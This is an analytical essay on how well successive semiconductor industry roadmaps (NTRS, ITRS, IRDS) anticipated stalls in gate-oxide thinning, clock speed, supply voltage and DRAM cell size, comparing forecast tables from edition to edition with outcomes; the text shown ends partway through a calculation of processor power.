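# How well industry technology roadmaps have foreseen stalls, from semiconductors to AI compute

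## What an industry roadmap promises and how its record can be checked

A technology roadmap is a published year-by-year schedule of the technical values an industry or company expects or intends to reach. Semiconductor makers kept an unusually thorough one. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the trade body of American chip firms, sponsored the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (NTRS), with editions in 1992, 1994 and 1997. In 1998 it invited its counterparts in Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join, and the roadmap became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), which ran until 2015. The engineering society IEEE followed it with the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS). Each edition covered about the next fifteen years, so a single year such as 2013 has forecasts from half a dozen dates.

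Several of the trends in those tables later stalled, meaning that their rate of improvement fell lastingly to a small fraction of what it had been, or to zero. Checking whether the chip industry's tables gave warning of these stalls is a first step toward judging whether a schedule for AI chips or data centres would do so.

### The trends and the terms

A chip is a piece of silicon carrying transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, and the wires between them. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, wrote in 1965 that the number of components on the cheapest-to-make chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he expected this to slow to a doubling every two years, a pattern known as Moore's Law. IEEE's *What is the IRDS?* traces the whole line of roadmaps back to the 1965 article.

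Robert Dennard and colleagues explained in 1974 why smaller transistors were also better. Kyu sets out the rule in *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps*, a study of the roadmaps as a management tool. If every dimension of a transistor and its voltage are divided by *k*, then current, capacitance and switching time all fall by a factor of *k*. Power per circuit, voltage times current, falls by a factor of *k*². Because *k*² times as many circuits fit into the same area, power per unit of area stays the same. With *k* at about 1.4, one generation brings twice as many transistors, each about 1.4 times as fast, on a chip that runs no hotter.

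That is Dennard scaling, and it depends on lowering the supply voltage (the voltage at which the chip runs) as dimensions shrink. Switching power rises with the square of the voltage. If designers shrink the dimensions by a factor of 1.4 and raise the speed as before but keep the voltage the same, power per unit area doubles.

Three terms for size come up often. Half-pitch is half the distance between repeated lines on a chip, and it was the ITRS's basic measure of feature size. Physical gate length is the length of the electrode that switches the transistor, measured on the finished chip. It can be much smaller than the half-pitch because manufacturers print the gate and then etch it narrower. In the 2001 tables, the half-pitch of memory chips (DRAM) was 130 nanometres (billionths of a metre), and the physical gate length of processors was 65 nanometres. A node is the name of a manufacturing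 generation, such as "130 nm". In 2001 the ITRS still tied the name to the DRAM half-pitch. By 2007 its committee had stopped using the word, saying that different products now shrank at different rates, but chip firms kept using it as a label.

### Why competitors wrote a schedule together

A new generation of chips needs exposure machines, materials, measuring instruments and design software. Most of these come from separate firms, but all must be ready in the same year. According to the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2007), suppliers must deliver early versions of their tools and materials two to three years before the first production that needs them. A toolmaker risks having no customers for an expensive machine if it guesses the date too early, and delaying every other firm if it guesses too late.

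National rivalry and money were also reasons for roadmapping. Japan had overtaken the United States in semiconductor market share by the mid-1980s, and Kyu recounts that American firms could no longer afford to duplicate each other's research. Spencer and Seidel (2004) give a history of the roadmaps in *International Technology Roadmaps*. Both worked at SEMATECH, the government-industry consortium in Texas that grew out of planning workshops in 1987 and 1988. About 200 people from industry, universities and government attended the three-day workshop behind the 1992 roadmap, and almost 300 came to the next one in 1994. The exercise cost about $1 million a year, a tiny fraction of the price of a chip factory. Gargini (2017), in *Roadmap evolution*, still argued for a "cooperative and synchronized allocation" of resources when the industry had to choose between finer printing and stacking transistors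 in three dimensions.

By 2001 the work had become a large volunteer effort. The ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001) lists 839 experts in the five regions, including 324 in the United States and 222 in Japan. Chip makers supplied 54% of the experts, equipment and materials firms 22%, and consortia, research institutes and universities nearly all the rest. They were probably the best-informed people available, but they also had a stake in the roadmap, since most worked for chip makers, which wanted the next tools to arrive on time and had reason to ask for them early.

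### How a table came about

The International Roadmap Committee, a central body with two to four members from each region, drew up the main tables. These gave figures by year for half-pitch, gate length, chip size, clock frequency, supply voltage, cost per transistor and other measures. Working groups for lithography (printing patterns on silicon), wiring, testing and other fields then set out what each figure would require of their own technology.

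The two levels were mechanically linked. A working group could name a headline row as the "driver" of one of its own rows, for example gate length for the depth of certain transistor regions. If the committee later moved the driver a year earlier, a change called a pull-in, the dependent rows moved with it by default. This saved a great deal of work, but it also makes agreement between chapters poor evidence that a date was sound, because the chapters could have inherited it from the same headline row.

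The headline numbers were deliberately optimistic. The ITRS committee wrote in 2001 that it based them partly on the economic strategy of maintaining the historical rate of progress, and that they provided a "top-down business incentive" to counter the working groups' tendency to become conservative. This practice predated the ITRS. In 1994, many experts doubted that Moore's Law would hold for another fifteen years, but Spencer and Seidel report that the participants did not agree on an "algorithm for slowing", so the coordinators framed the workshop around an extension of the law. Tables made this way are likely to be too optimistic just when a trend is ending.

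The roadmap's most distant forecasts add little to the trend line. The 2001 edition gives a half-pitch for each year up to 2007, when it reaches 65 nm, and then gives 45 nm for 2010, 32 nm for 2013 and 22 nm for 2016. Each of these last three values is about 0.7 times the one before. The committee itself suggested that readers might take this part of the table as a "challenge" to extend the trend.

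In 2001, "year of production" meant the year in which the first two companies were shipping 10,000 parts a month, the second within three months of the first. The fair comparison is therefore with the leading companies rather than the average factory, which ran well behind them.

### What the colours meant

The working groups could record doubt through the colours of the cells. White meant that manufacturable solutions existed and engineers were optimising them. Yellow meant that solutions were known but needed more development. Red meant "manufacturable solutions are not known", and people called a column full of red cells the Red Brick Wall. The 2007 edition also has a marking for interim solutions, which are workarounds that could let production start on time.

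The ITRS committee explained in 2001 that a red cell could mean two things. In some cases, the experts agreed that the industry would eventually reach the value, perhaps late, but had little confidence in any solution then proposed. In others, they agreed that the industry would never reach it, either because a workaround would make the number irrelevant or because progress would end. Both cases were the same red, so a reader trying to foresee a stall could not tell from the colour whether to expect a year's delay, a harmless change of design, or the end of the trend.

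A second difficulty is that red cells were normal. Kyu suggests that the fifteen-year span was deliberately long enough that the technologies at its far end would have no known solution at the start. A red cell fifteen years out is therefore almost automatic. How the red moves from one edition to the next matters more. Researchers are finding solutions at about the speed the schedule needs if the red moves to later calendar years with each edition, but too slowly if it stays at the same year as that year approaches.

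### Targets and forecasts

It is fair to object to scoring the ITRS's projections as forecasts. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, an online review of the industry's foresight, finds the clock-speed and voltage projections in editions up to 2005 highly overoptimistic, but does not treat them as a "clear indictment" of the ITRS's predictive powers, because the documents describe the numbers as targets. The ITRS committee had called the roadmap "not so much a forecasting exercise" as a way to show where research should focus, and added that no participating company had committed itself to meeting the targets.

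The documents do not consistently support this defence. The 2001 foreword states that the roadmap "predicts the main trends" of the industry over fifteen years, and a note under the tables describes the entries as "current best estimates" of when each technology would arrive. In 2007 the ITRS committee wrote that using the targets as guidelines to forecasting was "not unreasonable" where manufacturing solutions or acceptable workarounds were known. On that basis, white, yellow and interim cells can count as forecasts, and red cells as warnings. The industry's failure to reach a red number does not by itself make that number wrong, because the 2007 text states that red numbers are not targets.

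Outsiders used the roadmap's tables for planning, so a number that turned out too high would lose them the same money whether or not it was labeled a forecast. Spencer and Seidel describe how the US government used the roadmap to help set its priorities for semiconductor research and how SEMATECH adopted it as its strategic plan. Device physicists still measure new transistors against it. For example, *Quantum Transport Simulation of Sub-1-nm Gate Length Monolayer MoS2 Transistors* (2024) extrapolates from the 2013 edition to get a performance standard for a gate 0.34 nm long. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) scores the roadmap's estimates as forecasts and attributes failures such as the 10 GHz processor to relying on solutions long before anyone had developed and validated them.

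The self-fulfilling effect is harder to deal with. The ITRS committee conceded that people sometimes saw the roadmap as a self-fulfilling prophecy, and that this view was valid "to a certain extent" because companies benchmarked each other against it. If every supplier budgets for 65 nm in 2007, the industry is more likely to reach it that year, so an accurate forecast reflects coordination as much as foresight.

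A warning can also prevent the stall it predicts, because a red cell draws research money that can lead to a solution. Gargini, who sat on the ITRS's central committee, credits the roadmap method with removing several red brick walls in this way. He may well be right, but the claim is hard to test without a second chip industry that had no roadmap. Schaller (2001), in *Technological innovation in the semiconductor industry*, treats the roadmap as one important element in a wider industrial arrangement, and Kyu remarks that its effect on the industry had not been well studied. The roadmap's effect should be strongest where the obstacle was timing and money, and weakest where it was physics, since agreement on a committee cannot reduce transistor leakage. Stalls with a physical cause are therefore a fairer test of foresight.

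### Scoring a forecast against the outcome

A reader can check a roadmap's record by choosing one quantity and one calendar year, listing what each edition forecast for that year, and comparing the list with what the leading producers had when the year came. A single edition is not enough, because a forecast that its makers correct every two years can look accurate right up to the end. *A Universal Multi-Hierarchy Figure-of-Merit for On-Chip Computing and Communications* (2016) notes that the ITRS adjusted its predictions several times to match the observed pace of development.

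Warning time is the number of years from the first edition that marked the stall year red, or lowered the number for that year, to the stall itself, provided no later edition reversed the change. A warning of less than two or three years is of little use to a toolmaker with a machine already in development. Even ten years may be too short for researchers, because by Kyu's count breakthroughs typically took 12 to 15 years to find and bring to mass production.

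Each case then falls into one of four classes.

- Anticipated: the trend stalled, and earlier editions had a lowered forecast or a specific red warning at about the right date.
- Missed: the trend stalled while the latest editions still showed it continuing, in cells that were not red.
- Masked: the trend ended while the measure that the roadmap reported kept improving, often because its makers had replaced one quantity with another.
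- False alarm: the editions carried a warning, and the trend ran on past the date.

Some cases will be hard to classify. A red cell that still held an on-trend number is weak evidence that the roadmap anticipated a stall, and weaker still if the whole column was red. False alarms need counting as carefully as stalls, because a warning that appears in every edition does not help readers identify the real stall. The wall that the 1999 edition placed at 100 nm is the obvious candidate for a false alarm. A false alarm is not necessarily a mistake, though, since the warning may have led to the solution. Masking has also occurred with Moore's Law itself. People first used the law for the number of components on a chip, then for transistor size and speed, and turned to parallel designs once clock speeds had levelled off.

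Forecasts of the area of a DRAM memory cell are a good first case for checking a roadmap's record. Kyu collected them from successive editions, and the table gives those for 2013 and 2017.

| Edition | Forecast for 2013 (µm²) | Forecast for 2017 (µm²) |
|---|---|---|
| ITRS 2001 | 0.0041 | – |
| ITRS 2003 | 0.0061 | 0.0025 |
| ITRS 2005 | 0.0061 | 0.0024 |
| ITRS 2007 | 0.0061 | 0.0024 |
| ITRS 2009 | 0.0038 | 0.0013 |
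| ITRS 2011 | 0.0031 | 0.0013 |
| ITRS 2013 | 0.0047 | 0.0016 |
| IRDS 2017 | – | 0.00265 |

In 2001 the entry for 2013 was red. The 2013 edition puts the industry at that size in 2014, about a year late, so this was a mild case of red. For 2017, the 2007 edition's forecast, made ten years ahead, came within about 10% of the figure that the IRDS gave in 2017. After a breakthrough, the next two editions cut the forecast almost in half, and the 2017 figure turned out to be twice what they had forecast. Even the 2013 edition, only four years ahead, forecast a much smaller cell than the industry reached. The newer forecasts were less accurate here, apparently because their makers extrapolated from a recent success.

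The cell was shrinking more slowly, but progress had not yet stalled. According to each edition's entry for its own year, the cell shrank by about 25% a year from 2009 to 2013 and by about 13% a year from 2013 to 2017. The roadmap's makers also supplied those entries, so a firmer verdict would need independent measurements of commercial chips.

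## 1992–2001: forecasts that were too slow, and the warning of a wall at 100 nm

The roadmaps of the 1990s underestimated how fast chip features would shrink. The 1994 NTRS assumed that each generation would take three years and reduce features to 0.7 times their previous size, but the leading firms took only two years per generation.

Two generations halve the feature size, since 0.7 × 0.7 is about 0.5. If a generation lasts *T* years, each year multiplies the size by 0.5 to the power 1/(2*T*). The ITRS committee calculated in 2001 that this means a reduction of 10.9% a year for three-year generations and 15.9% for two-year ones. Over nine years, the difference compounds: a 350 nm feature shrinks to about 124 nm at the slower rate and about 74 nm at the faster one. About 2.8 times as many transistors fit into the same area at 74 nm as at 124 nm.

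The table shows the year that successive roadmaps gave for each feature size. The dates for the 1992 and 1994 editions come from Spencer and Seidel. Those for the 1999 edition come from Kahng's *ITRS-2001 Overview* (2002), a set of lecture slides by the chairman of the ITRS design group. In the last column, dates up to 2001 are outcomes and later dates are forecasts.

| Feature size | 1992 roadmap | 1994 roadmap | 1999 edition | 2001 edition |
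|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 nm | 1995 | 1995 | – | 1995 |
| 250 nm | 1998 | 1998 | – | 1997 |
| 180 nm | 2001 | 2001 | 1999 | 1999 |
| 130 nm (120 nm in 1992) | 2004 | 2004 | 2002 | 2001 |
| 100 nm | 2007 | 2007 | 2005 | 2003 |
| 70 nm | – | 2010 | 2008 | 2006 |

By 2001 the industry was three years ahead of the 1992 and 1994 schedules. It had reached 130 nm instead of the forecast 180 nm, so it could fit almost twice as many transistors into the same area. The 1992 table ends at 100 nm in 2007. In October of that year, *The High-k Solution* (Bohr, Chau and colleagues, 2007), an IEEE Spectrum article by four Intel engineers, reported that the 65 nm generation was still common and that two Intel factories were preparing to make 45 nm processors. These sizes are node names rather than measurements, but the gap between them and the forecast is too large for the naming to explain.

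The roadmap was deliberately optimistic, but its forecasts were still too slow because the trend its coordinators had extended sped up. An earlier, more ambitious plan came from MicroTech 2000, a workshop that a government advisory committee held in April 1991 on whether American firms could bring chip technology forward by about one generation. The plan called for 180 nm in 1998 and 120 nm in 2000, and the industry reached 180 nm in 1999 and 130 nm in 2001. The 1992 roadmap grew out of an update of that plan but put 120 nm in 2004. Spencer and Seidel report a general sense at the time that firms could speed up, along with doubt about whether it would pay.

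### Why the roadmap kept expecting a slowdown

Gargini (2023), in *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues*, traces part of the acceleration to Intel. The company had lost the memory market to Japanese firms by 1985, and in 1989, when its manufacturing technology was about four years behind theirs, it decided to introduce a new process every two years. This explains why processors caught up with memory chips, but it explains less well why memory chips themselves shrank faster. In 2001, the ITRS committee offered a more general explanation, that companies used the roadmap's figures as targets to beat. Firms could see from the published dates how early they had to be to lead, and their competition quickly made those dates obsolete.

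The committee nevertheless kept forecasting a return to three-year generations. It did so in 1999, then had to bring 130 nm forward from 2002 to 2001. In 2001 it forecast the same return, but acknowledged that it might have to bring the next dates forward too. Kahng's summary of the 2001 forecast ends with "so we have said before". An outsider who took the expected slowdown as a sign of an approaching limit would have been misled at least twice.

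Other rows of the 1992 table forecast faster change than occurred. Logic chips were supposed to grow from 250 mm² in 1992 to 800 mm² in 2001 and 1,250 mm² in 2007. By 2001 the ITRS was modelling processors at a constant 310 mm² for servers and 140 mm² for desktop machines. If the 1992 row describes server processors, chip area had grown by about 2% a year instead of the planned 14%, a stall that the 1992 table did not include. The table also forecast that the cost of processing a square centimetre of silicon would fall from $4.00 to $3.50. By 2001 that cost was slowly rising, according to a talk by Robert Doering of Texas Instruments, a member of the roadmap committee, in the National Research Council's *Productivity Trends in the Semiconductor Industry* (2004).

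For memory chips, the two errors partly cancelled out. The 1992 roadmap forecast a 1-gigabit DRAM chip of 500 mm² for 2001. The 2001 edition lists 512 megabits on 127 mm² for chips in volume production. The comparison is rough, since the 1992 dates refer to the start of production. The industry had packed bits almost twice as densely as planned but put only half as many on a chip. Bits per chip had once quadrupled every three years, but now did so every four. Faster shrinking partly made up for chips that had stopped growing, so someone who followed only feature size would have missed the slowdown.

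### The wall at 100 nm

The 1999 edition was the first to warn prominently of a potential Red Brick Wall, also called the "100 nm Wall", which could block further scaling by 2005. Two years later, the ITRS committee wrote that the industry could reach it as early as 2003.

The expected wall was still at 100 nm, but the industry was now forecast to reach that size in 2003 instead of 2005. This made the warning more serious, because researchers had two fewer years to find solutions.

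Contemporary accounts differed by about three years on where the wall stood. The trade magazine Semiconductor Digest reported that the 1999 tables were the first to separate near-term needs, up to 100 nm and 2005, from long-term ones, and that the long-term tables looked like a wall of red boxes. Solid State Technology placed the wall at the move to 70 nm in 2008, and added that earlier editions also had red boxes, but they were less visible.

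*The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (1999) called the gate stack, the gate and the insulator beneath it, the most pressing problem in scaling transistors to 100 nm and beyond. Gargini told Semiconductor Digest that he saw no limitations for five years, but that after 2005 the industry would have to replace both the gate oxide and the silicon gate, two of its key technologies since the 1960s.

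### Why the oxide could not keep thinning

The gate of a transistor sits on a thin insulating layer, traditionally silicon dioxide. The channel, the strip of silicon that carries the current, lies under this layer. The gate, insulator and channel form a capacitor, and a voltage on the gate draws charge into the channel and turns the transistor on. The gate's control over the channel depends on the capacitance per unit of area, *C* = *κε*₀/*t*, where *t* is the thickness of the insulator, *κ* is the dielectric constant of the material and *ε*₀ is a physical constant. A shorter gate needs more capacitance per unit of area to keep control. If the material stays the same, the only way to get it is to make the insulator thinner.

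The 1999 schedule, as Kahng reproduces it, did exactly that.

| Year | Planned oxide thickness (nm, equivalent) |
|---|---|
| 1999 | 1.9–2.5 |
| 2002 | 1.5–1.9 |
| 2005 | 1.0–1.5 |
| 2008 | 0.8–1.2 |
| 2011 | 0.6–0.8 |
| 2014 | 0.5–0.6 |

An electron without enough energy to cross an insulator can still appear on the other side, through a quantum effect called tunnelling. The probability of this rises roughly exponentially as the insulator gets thinner, so removing a fraction of a nanometre can multiply the leakage several times over. The transistor then draws current and gives off heat even when idle. Intel had already built an experimental transistor with an oxide only 0.8 nm thick, less than three atomic layers, but Doering explained that an oxide so thin loses most of its insulating ability.

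Tunnelling was a known problem long before the 1999 edition. Carver Mead at Caltech calculated in 1971 that it would become too strong for many uses once the oxide was about 5 nm thick, and according to Gargini, Gordon Moore was asking by 1991 what the industry would do about it. Estimates of the limit fell as engineers learned to tolerate some leakage. The National Academies' *Future Directions for Low Power Electronics* assumes a 3 nm oxide to avoid tunnelling, and arrives at a shortest workable channel of about 100 nm. The industry went below both figures. In 1995 Dennard and two co-authors published guidelines that treated tunnelling through the oxide as relatively unproblematic until 2004. The 1999 edition mainly contributed a date that suppliers could plan around.

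The solution was to raise the dielectric constant, *κ*. A "high-k" material gives the same capacitance in a thicker layer, which far fewer electrons tunnel through. An engineer quoted in Physics Today's *Semiconductor industry switches to hafnium based transistors* put the constant of the likely material, a derivative of hafnium oxide, at six to eight times that of silicon dioxide. In principle, 3 nm of it would then have the same capacitance as 0.4 to 0.5 nm of silicon dioxide. The roadmap gave "equivalent" thicknesses because a physical layer of silicon dioxide 0.5 nm thick was unrealistic, but a thicker high-k layer could match its capacitance.

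The new insulator, however, worked poorly with the old gates, which engineers had made from polysilicon, a form of silicon. When the transistor is on, a thin zone at the bottom of such a gate loses its mobile charge and acts as extra insulation. The ITRS committee warned in 2001 that this effect, together with boron leaking out of the gate, would cancel the benefit of high-k. *Intel's Breakthrough in High-K Gate Dielectric Drives Moore's Law* (2004) recounts that Intel's researchers had to find new metals for the gate as well.

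### What the 2001 edition expected, and what came

The committee called progress through new materials "equivalent scaling". In 2001 it expected such materials to extend the life of the ordinary flat transistor by five to ten years, and it gave dates for several of the changes.

| Change | Expected in the 2001 edition | First production, according to Gargini |
|---|---|---|
| Strained silicon | after 2007 | 2003 |
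| High-k insulator | around 2005, for low-power chips | 2007 |
| Metal gate | by about 2007 | 2007 |
| Multi-gate transistor | by about 2007 | 2011 |

Strained silicon came first. Engineers stretch or compress the silicon crystal in the channel so that charge moves more easily, which increases current without a thinner oxide. The 2001 edition lists strained layers only as a possible improvement for the challenges beyond 2007, but the industry had them at least four years earlier than that. This was the roadmap's worst timing error here, and the most consequential, because strain helped the industry get past 100 nm.

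For high-k, the ITRS committee's date was two years early and its reasoning led it to the wrong market. It had expected low-power chips, mainly for portable devices, to need the material first. This was sensible, because chips with much tighter leakage limits should reach them sooner. In the 2001 device tables in Kahng's slides, the limit for a fast processor is 0.01 microamps per micrometre of transistor width in 2001, rising to 1 in 2007 and 10 in 2016. For chips with the lowest standby power, the limit in 2001 is ten thousand times smaller, at a millionth of a microamp per micrometre, and stays there until 2007. (These figures are for current that leaks from one end of the channel to the other when the transistor is off, which adds to the leak through the oxide.)

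Yet the change that Gargini dates to 2007 came in Intel's Core 2 processors, which Bohr and colleagues advertised for demanding music, video and gaming software. The expected order was probably wrong because price and willingness to take risks mattered as well as leakage. Intel could spread the cost of a difficult new process over millions of expensive chips. Kahng's slides also give a separate date for high-performance chips, "2007 or beyond", which was right. The date for metal gates was also right, although the tables seem to place high-k about two years before them, whereas Intel introduced the two together. In Intel's announcement of January 2007, Gordon Moore called the change the biggest in transistor technology since the late 1960s.

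In a multi-gate transistor, such as the FinFET, the channel stands up like a fin and the gate covers more than one side of it, which gives the gate more control. The process-integration group thought such transistors might enter production by about 2007. In the same document, the factory group expected the move away from the conventional flat transistor around 2010, which was within a year of when it happened. An outsider could not have known which group's chapter to believe. The general estimate that the flat transistor would last five to ten more years was barely right, since the change came in the tenth year.

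### Oxide thinning stalled, and density did not

The 1999 roadmap's warning about the oxide was right. The roadmap scheduled layers of 1.0 to 1.5 nm for 2005, and *IEDM 1999 focused on CMOS solutions*, Burggraaf's conference report from the time, identifies this range as the one the roadmap listed as problematic. The oxide reached 1.2 nm, about five atoms, in the 90 nm generation and got no thinner in the 65 nm generation, which Bohr and colleagues attribute to leakage. Since the roadmap had 90 nm in production in 2004, readers of the 1999 edition had about five years' notice, which is enough for a toolmaker to change plans but rather short for anyone starting research on a new insulator.

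I would count this as an anticipated stall, with a reservation about the numbers. The planned thickness kept falling smoothly to 0.5 nm, so a reader who copied the row without its colours would have missed the warning. The warning was still specific, because the ITRS committee named the gate stack as the most pressing problem and explained the mechanism. Using equivalent thickness also allowed the row to continue after the physical oxide had stopped shrinking. The committee was open about this, so it would be harsh to call it masking.

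The warning of a wall at 100 nm was wrong about transistor density. The 1999 edition raised the possibility that Moore's Law itself would be blocked by 2005. Chip makers had passed 100 nm by then and were two generations further on by 2007, and memory cells were still shrinking a decade later. The mistake was to infer a limit on density from a limit on oxide thickness. Oxides had always thinned as transistors shrank, but a smaller transistor could be printed without a thinner oxide. Engineers could leave the oxide at 1.2 nm, strain the silicon, accept more leakage and keep adding transistors, though they lost part of the gain in speed and power that used to come with each generation.

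The committee warned that scaling might end if no real breakthroughs came. Breakthroughs came, so the outcome does not refute the warning. But a conditional warning is of little use to an investor or a government without an estimate of how likely the breakthroughs are, and the roadmap included none.

### Did the warning prevent the wall?

Gargini says it did. In his account, people had ignored the tunnelling problem for decades, until the founding of the ITRS in 1998 made it possible to mobilise the resources to deal with it. The United States government allocated more than $400 million to nanotechnology research in 2001, and other countries soon followed with similar sums. IMEC, a Belgian research centre, then showed that the solutions were feasible. Gargini chaired the roadmap and had been Intel's director of technology strategy, so he knew the events at first hand but also had an interest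 in crediting the roadmap.

The dates only partly support Gargini's claim. Semiconductor Digest reported in November 2003 that Robert Chau of Intel had led a team on new gate insulators for five years, which would mean the work began in about 1998, a year before the 1999 edition appeared. Gate oxides were a major focus of the electron-devices conference in December 1999, but researchers met only two weeks after the roadmap's official release and must have done their experiments earlier. Many of the same people probably worked on both the roadmap and the research, in which case the roadmap reflected researchers' existing concerns as much as it prompted their work. An earlier edition or a draft could still have influenced Intel, so this evidence weakens Gargini's claim but doesn't disprove it.

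Gargini's account gives another reason to doubt that the warning directed research. SEMATECH, the organisation closest to the warning, declined to build prototypes of the new transistors. Much of the government money also went at first to the idea of self-assembling transistors, and by his account industry and governments agreed on a more balanced split only by 2005, the year the wall was originally due.

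I think the order of events weakens the claim that the warning of a wall at 100 nm defeated itself. High-k and metal gates arrived in 2007, after the industry had passed 100 nm and made two generations of processors with the old oxide, so research on them cannot have got chips through the wall in 2003 or 2005. Strained silicon helped to do that, years earlier than the roadmap had forecast. The claim is much stronger for 45 nm and below, where high-k and metal gates let engineers raise the gate's capacitance again without the old leakage.

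Tunnelling appeared at almost the thickness the roadmap had marked, and it stopped the oxide from getting thinner for good. By contrast, an earlier warning about printing with light was a false alarm. When Doering joined Texas Instruments, chips had features of about 2 microns, and engineers were predicting that printing with light would stop working at about 1 micron. It was still working at 0.1 micron in 2001.

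To learn more, a historian would need the firms' research budgets and project proposals from before and after each edition. If spending on gate insulators jumped once the cells turned red, and rose more than spending on equally serious problems marked white or yellow, that would be good evidence that the red marking had an effect. If engineers solved the red problems that attracted little new money at about the same rate as those that attracted more, the danger was probably less than the colour implied.

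## 2001–2007: the end of rising clock speeds and falling voltages

Engineers got past 100 nm partly by accepting transistors that leaked more current, and leakage soon limited how fast chips could run. A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it takes per second, and one gigahertz (GHz) is a billion steps per second. Until 2000, the ITRS committee modelled clock speed as doubling with every generation of chips.

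The table shows the clock speeds, in GHz, that four editions forecast for a leading processor. The 2003 column comes from the ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003) and the 2005 column from its *Executive Summary* (2005).

| Year | 2001 edition | 2003 edition | 2005 edition | 2007 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.7 | – | – | – |
| 2003 | 3.1 | 3.0 | – | – |
| 2005 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | – |
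| 2007 | 6.7 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 4.7 |
| 2010 | 11.5 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 5.9 |
| 2013 | 19.3 | 23.0 | 23.0 | 7.3 |
| 2016 | 28.8 | 39.7 | 39.7 | 9.2 |
| 2020 | – | – | 73.1 | 12.4 |
| 2022 | – | – | – | 14.3 |

The clock speed forecast for 2016 rose by 38% between the 2001 and 2003 editions. In 2005 the committee repeated the 2003 figures for every year that both editions cover. In 2007 it cut the 2016 figure by 77%. The 2001 edition forecast a 10 GHz processor by 2010, the 2003 and 2005 editions forecast one in 2008, and the 2007 edition forecast one in 2018.

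Clock speeds had almost stopped rising well before that cut. Intel's fastest desktop processor ran at 2 GHz in August 2001 and 3.8 GHz in November 2004, a rise of about 22% a year. Intel had cancelled a planned 4 GHz version in October 2004. Its mainstream desktop chips peaked at a little over 4 GHz in 2016, and its fastest reached 6.2 GHz in short bursts in 2024, a rise of about 2.5% a year since 2004. IBM sold a 4.7 GHz server processor in 2007, so the 2007 edition's figure for its own year was right for the fastest chip.

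The near-term forecasts were good until the stall. In 2001 the committee forecast 4.0 GHz for 2004, within about 5% of what Intel reached. But the 2005 edition still gave 5.2 GHz for 2005, a third more than Intel was selling that year. A reader could have found this error without technical knowledge by checking the speeds of processors on sale.

One possible excuse is that the row describes the "local" clock, the highest frequency inside a small part of the chip. Signals that cross the whole chip take longer. At the 73 GHz forecast for 2020, light would travel only about 4 mm in one clock cycle, and the chip was expected to be nearly 18 mm across. Slides by Rusu (2001), an Intel engineer, reproduce an earlier roadmap's row for the clock across the chip, which rises only from 1.2 GHz in 1999 to 2.7 GHz in 2008.

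This does not excuse the forecast. The design chapter of the 2007 edition uses the same 4.7 GHz for the clock of the whole processor, so the committee was not separating the two measures by then. The slower row was no better as a warning. It gives 2.0 GHz for 2004, about half of what Intel reached, and was closer in 2008 only because actual clock speeds had stopped rising.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

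A circuit uses energy each time it switches, because it charges and discharges the capacitance of its transistors and wires. The power this takes is

*P* = *C* × *V*² × *f*

where *C* is the capacitance that switches in an average clock cycle, *V* is the supply voltage and *f* is the clock frequency. As long as the voltage fell with each generation, as Dennard scaling requires, designers could raise the frequency without much more heat. Once the voltage stays put, a clock that is twice as fast needs twice the power, unless less of the chip switches.

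Supply voltages stopped falling because of a second kind of leakage, separate from the current through the gate oxide. A transistor turns on when its gate voltage passes a threshold. Its speed depends largely on how far the supply voltage exceeds that threshold, so designers who lower the supply voltage have to lower the threshold too. But a transistor with a low threshold never quite turns off. At room temperature, the current that still flows through it rises up to tenfold for every 0.06 V cut from the threshold.

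If the threshold is 0.3 V at a supply of 1.1 V, and both fall in proportion until the supply is 0.4 V, the threshold drops to about 0.11 V and the leakage is at least 1,500 times higher. The 2001 edition's device tables, which Kahng reproduced, show a similar increase. The permitted leakage of a fast transistor rises a thousandfold between 2001 and 2016, while the number of transistors on the chip was supposed to keep doubling.

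Dennard and his colleagues had already written in 1974 that this part of a transistor's behaviour does not scale with the rest. In their 1995 guidelines, Dennard and his co-writers concluded that the threshold, like tunnelling, would be manageable until 2004, which turned out to be the year Intel's clock speeds levelled off.

The next table gives the forecast supply voltage of high-performance chips, in volts.

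| Year | 2001 edition | 2003 edition | 2005 edition | 2007 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.1 | – | – | – |
| 2003 | 1.0 | 1.2 | – | – |
| 2005 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | – |
| 2007 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2010 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2013 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2016 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2020 | – | – | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| 2022 | – | – | – | 0.65 |

The roadmap revised its voltage forecast in 2003, four years before its clock forecast. In an online review comparing the editions, Sebastian Nickel dates both revisions to 2007, but the 2003 tables already list 0.8 V for 2016. They also list 1.2 V for 2003, which is higher than the 2001 edition's figure for 2001.

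The stall shows more clearly in the date the roadmap gave for reaching a particular voltage than in the voltage it gave for a particular year. In 2001 the ITRS committee expected fast processors to reach 0.5 V in 2013, twelve years ahead. In 2003 it did not expect this until after 2018, and in 2007 not until after 2022, both more than fifteen years ahead. The expected date was moving back at least as fast as time passed.

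The forecasts for other chips moved the opposite way. In 2001, the committee expected fast processors to have the lowest voltage of all in 2016, at 0.4 V, compared with 0.6 V for chips designed to use little power in operation. In 2003, it expected 0.8 V for the fast processors and 0.5 V for the low-power chips. The order probably reversed because the first forecast relied on fast processors tolerating very leaky transistors. Without that tolerance, a chip needs a higher voltage to run fast.

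The committee partly anticipated the voltage stall. It lowered its expectations at about the time progress slowed, which gave outsiders little or no warning, but anyone who read the 2003 table would have known the state of voltage scaling. The committee's later forecasts were still somewhat optimistic. Fast desktop processors still run at more than 1 V at their top speeds.

### The 1,150-watt processor

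The published tables show how much the forecast clock speed depended on a low voltage. The 2001 edition's processor for 2016 runs at 28.8 GHz and uses 288 W at 0.4 V. At 0.8 V, the figure in the next three full editions, its switching power would be four times as high, or about 1,150 W. Over the chip's projected area of 310 mm², that is 3.7 W per square millimetre, compared with a limit of 0.64 W in the 2005 and 2007 editions.

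Those two editions also cap the power of such a chip at 198 W from 2008 onwards. To get down from 1,150 W to 198 W at 0.8 V, designers would have to slow the clock in proportion:

28.8 GHz × 198 / 1,152 ≈ 4.9 GHz

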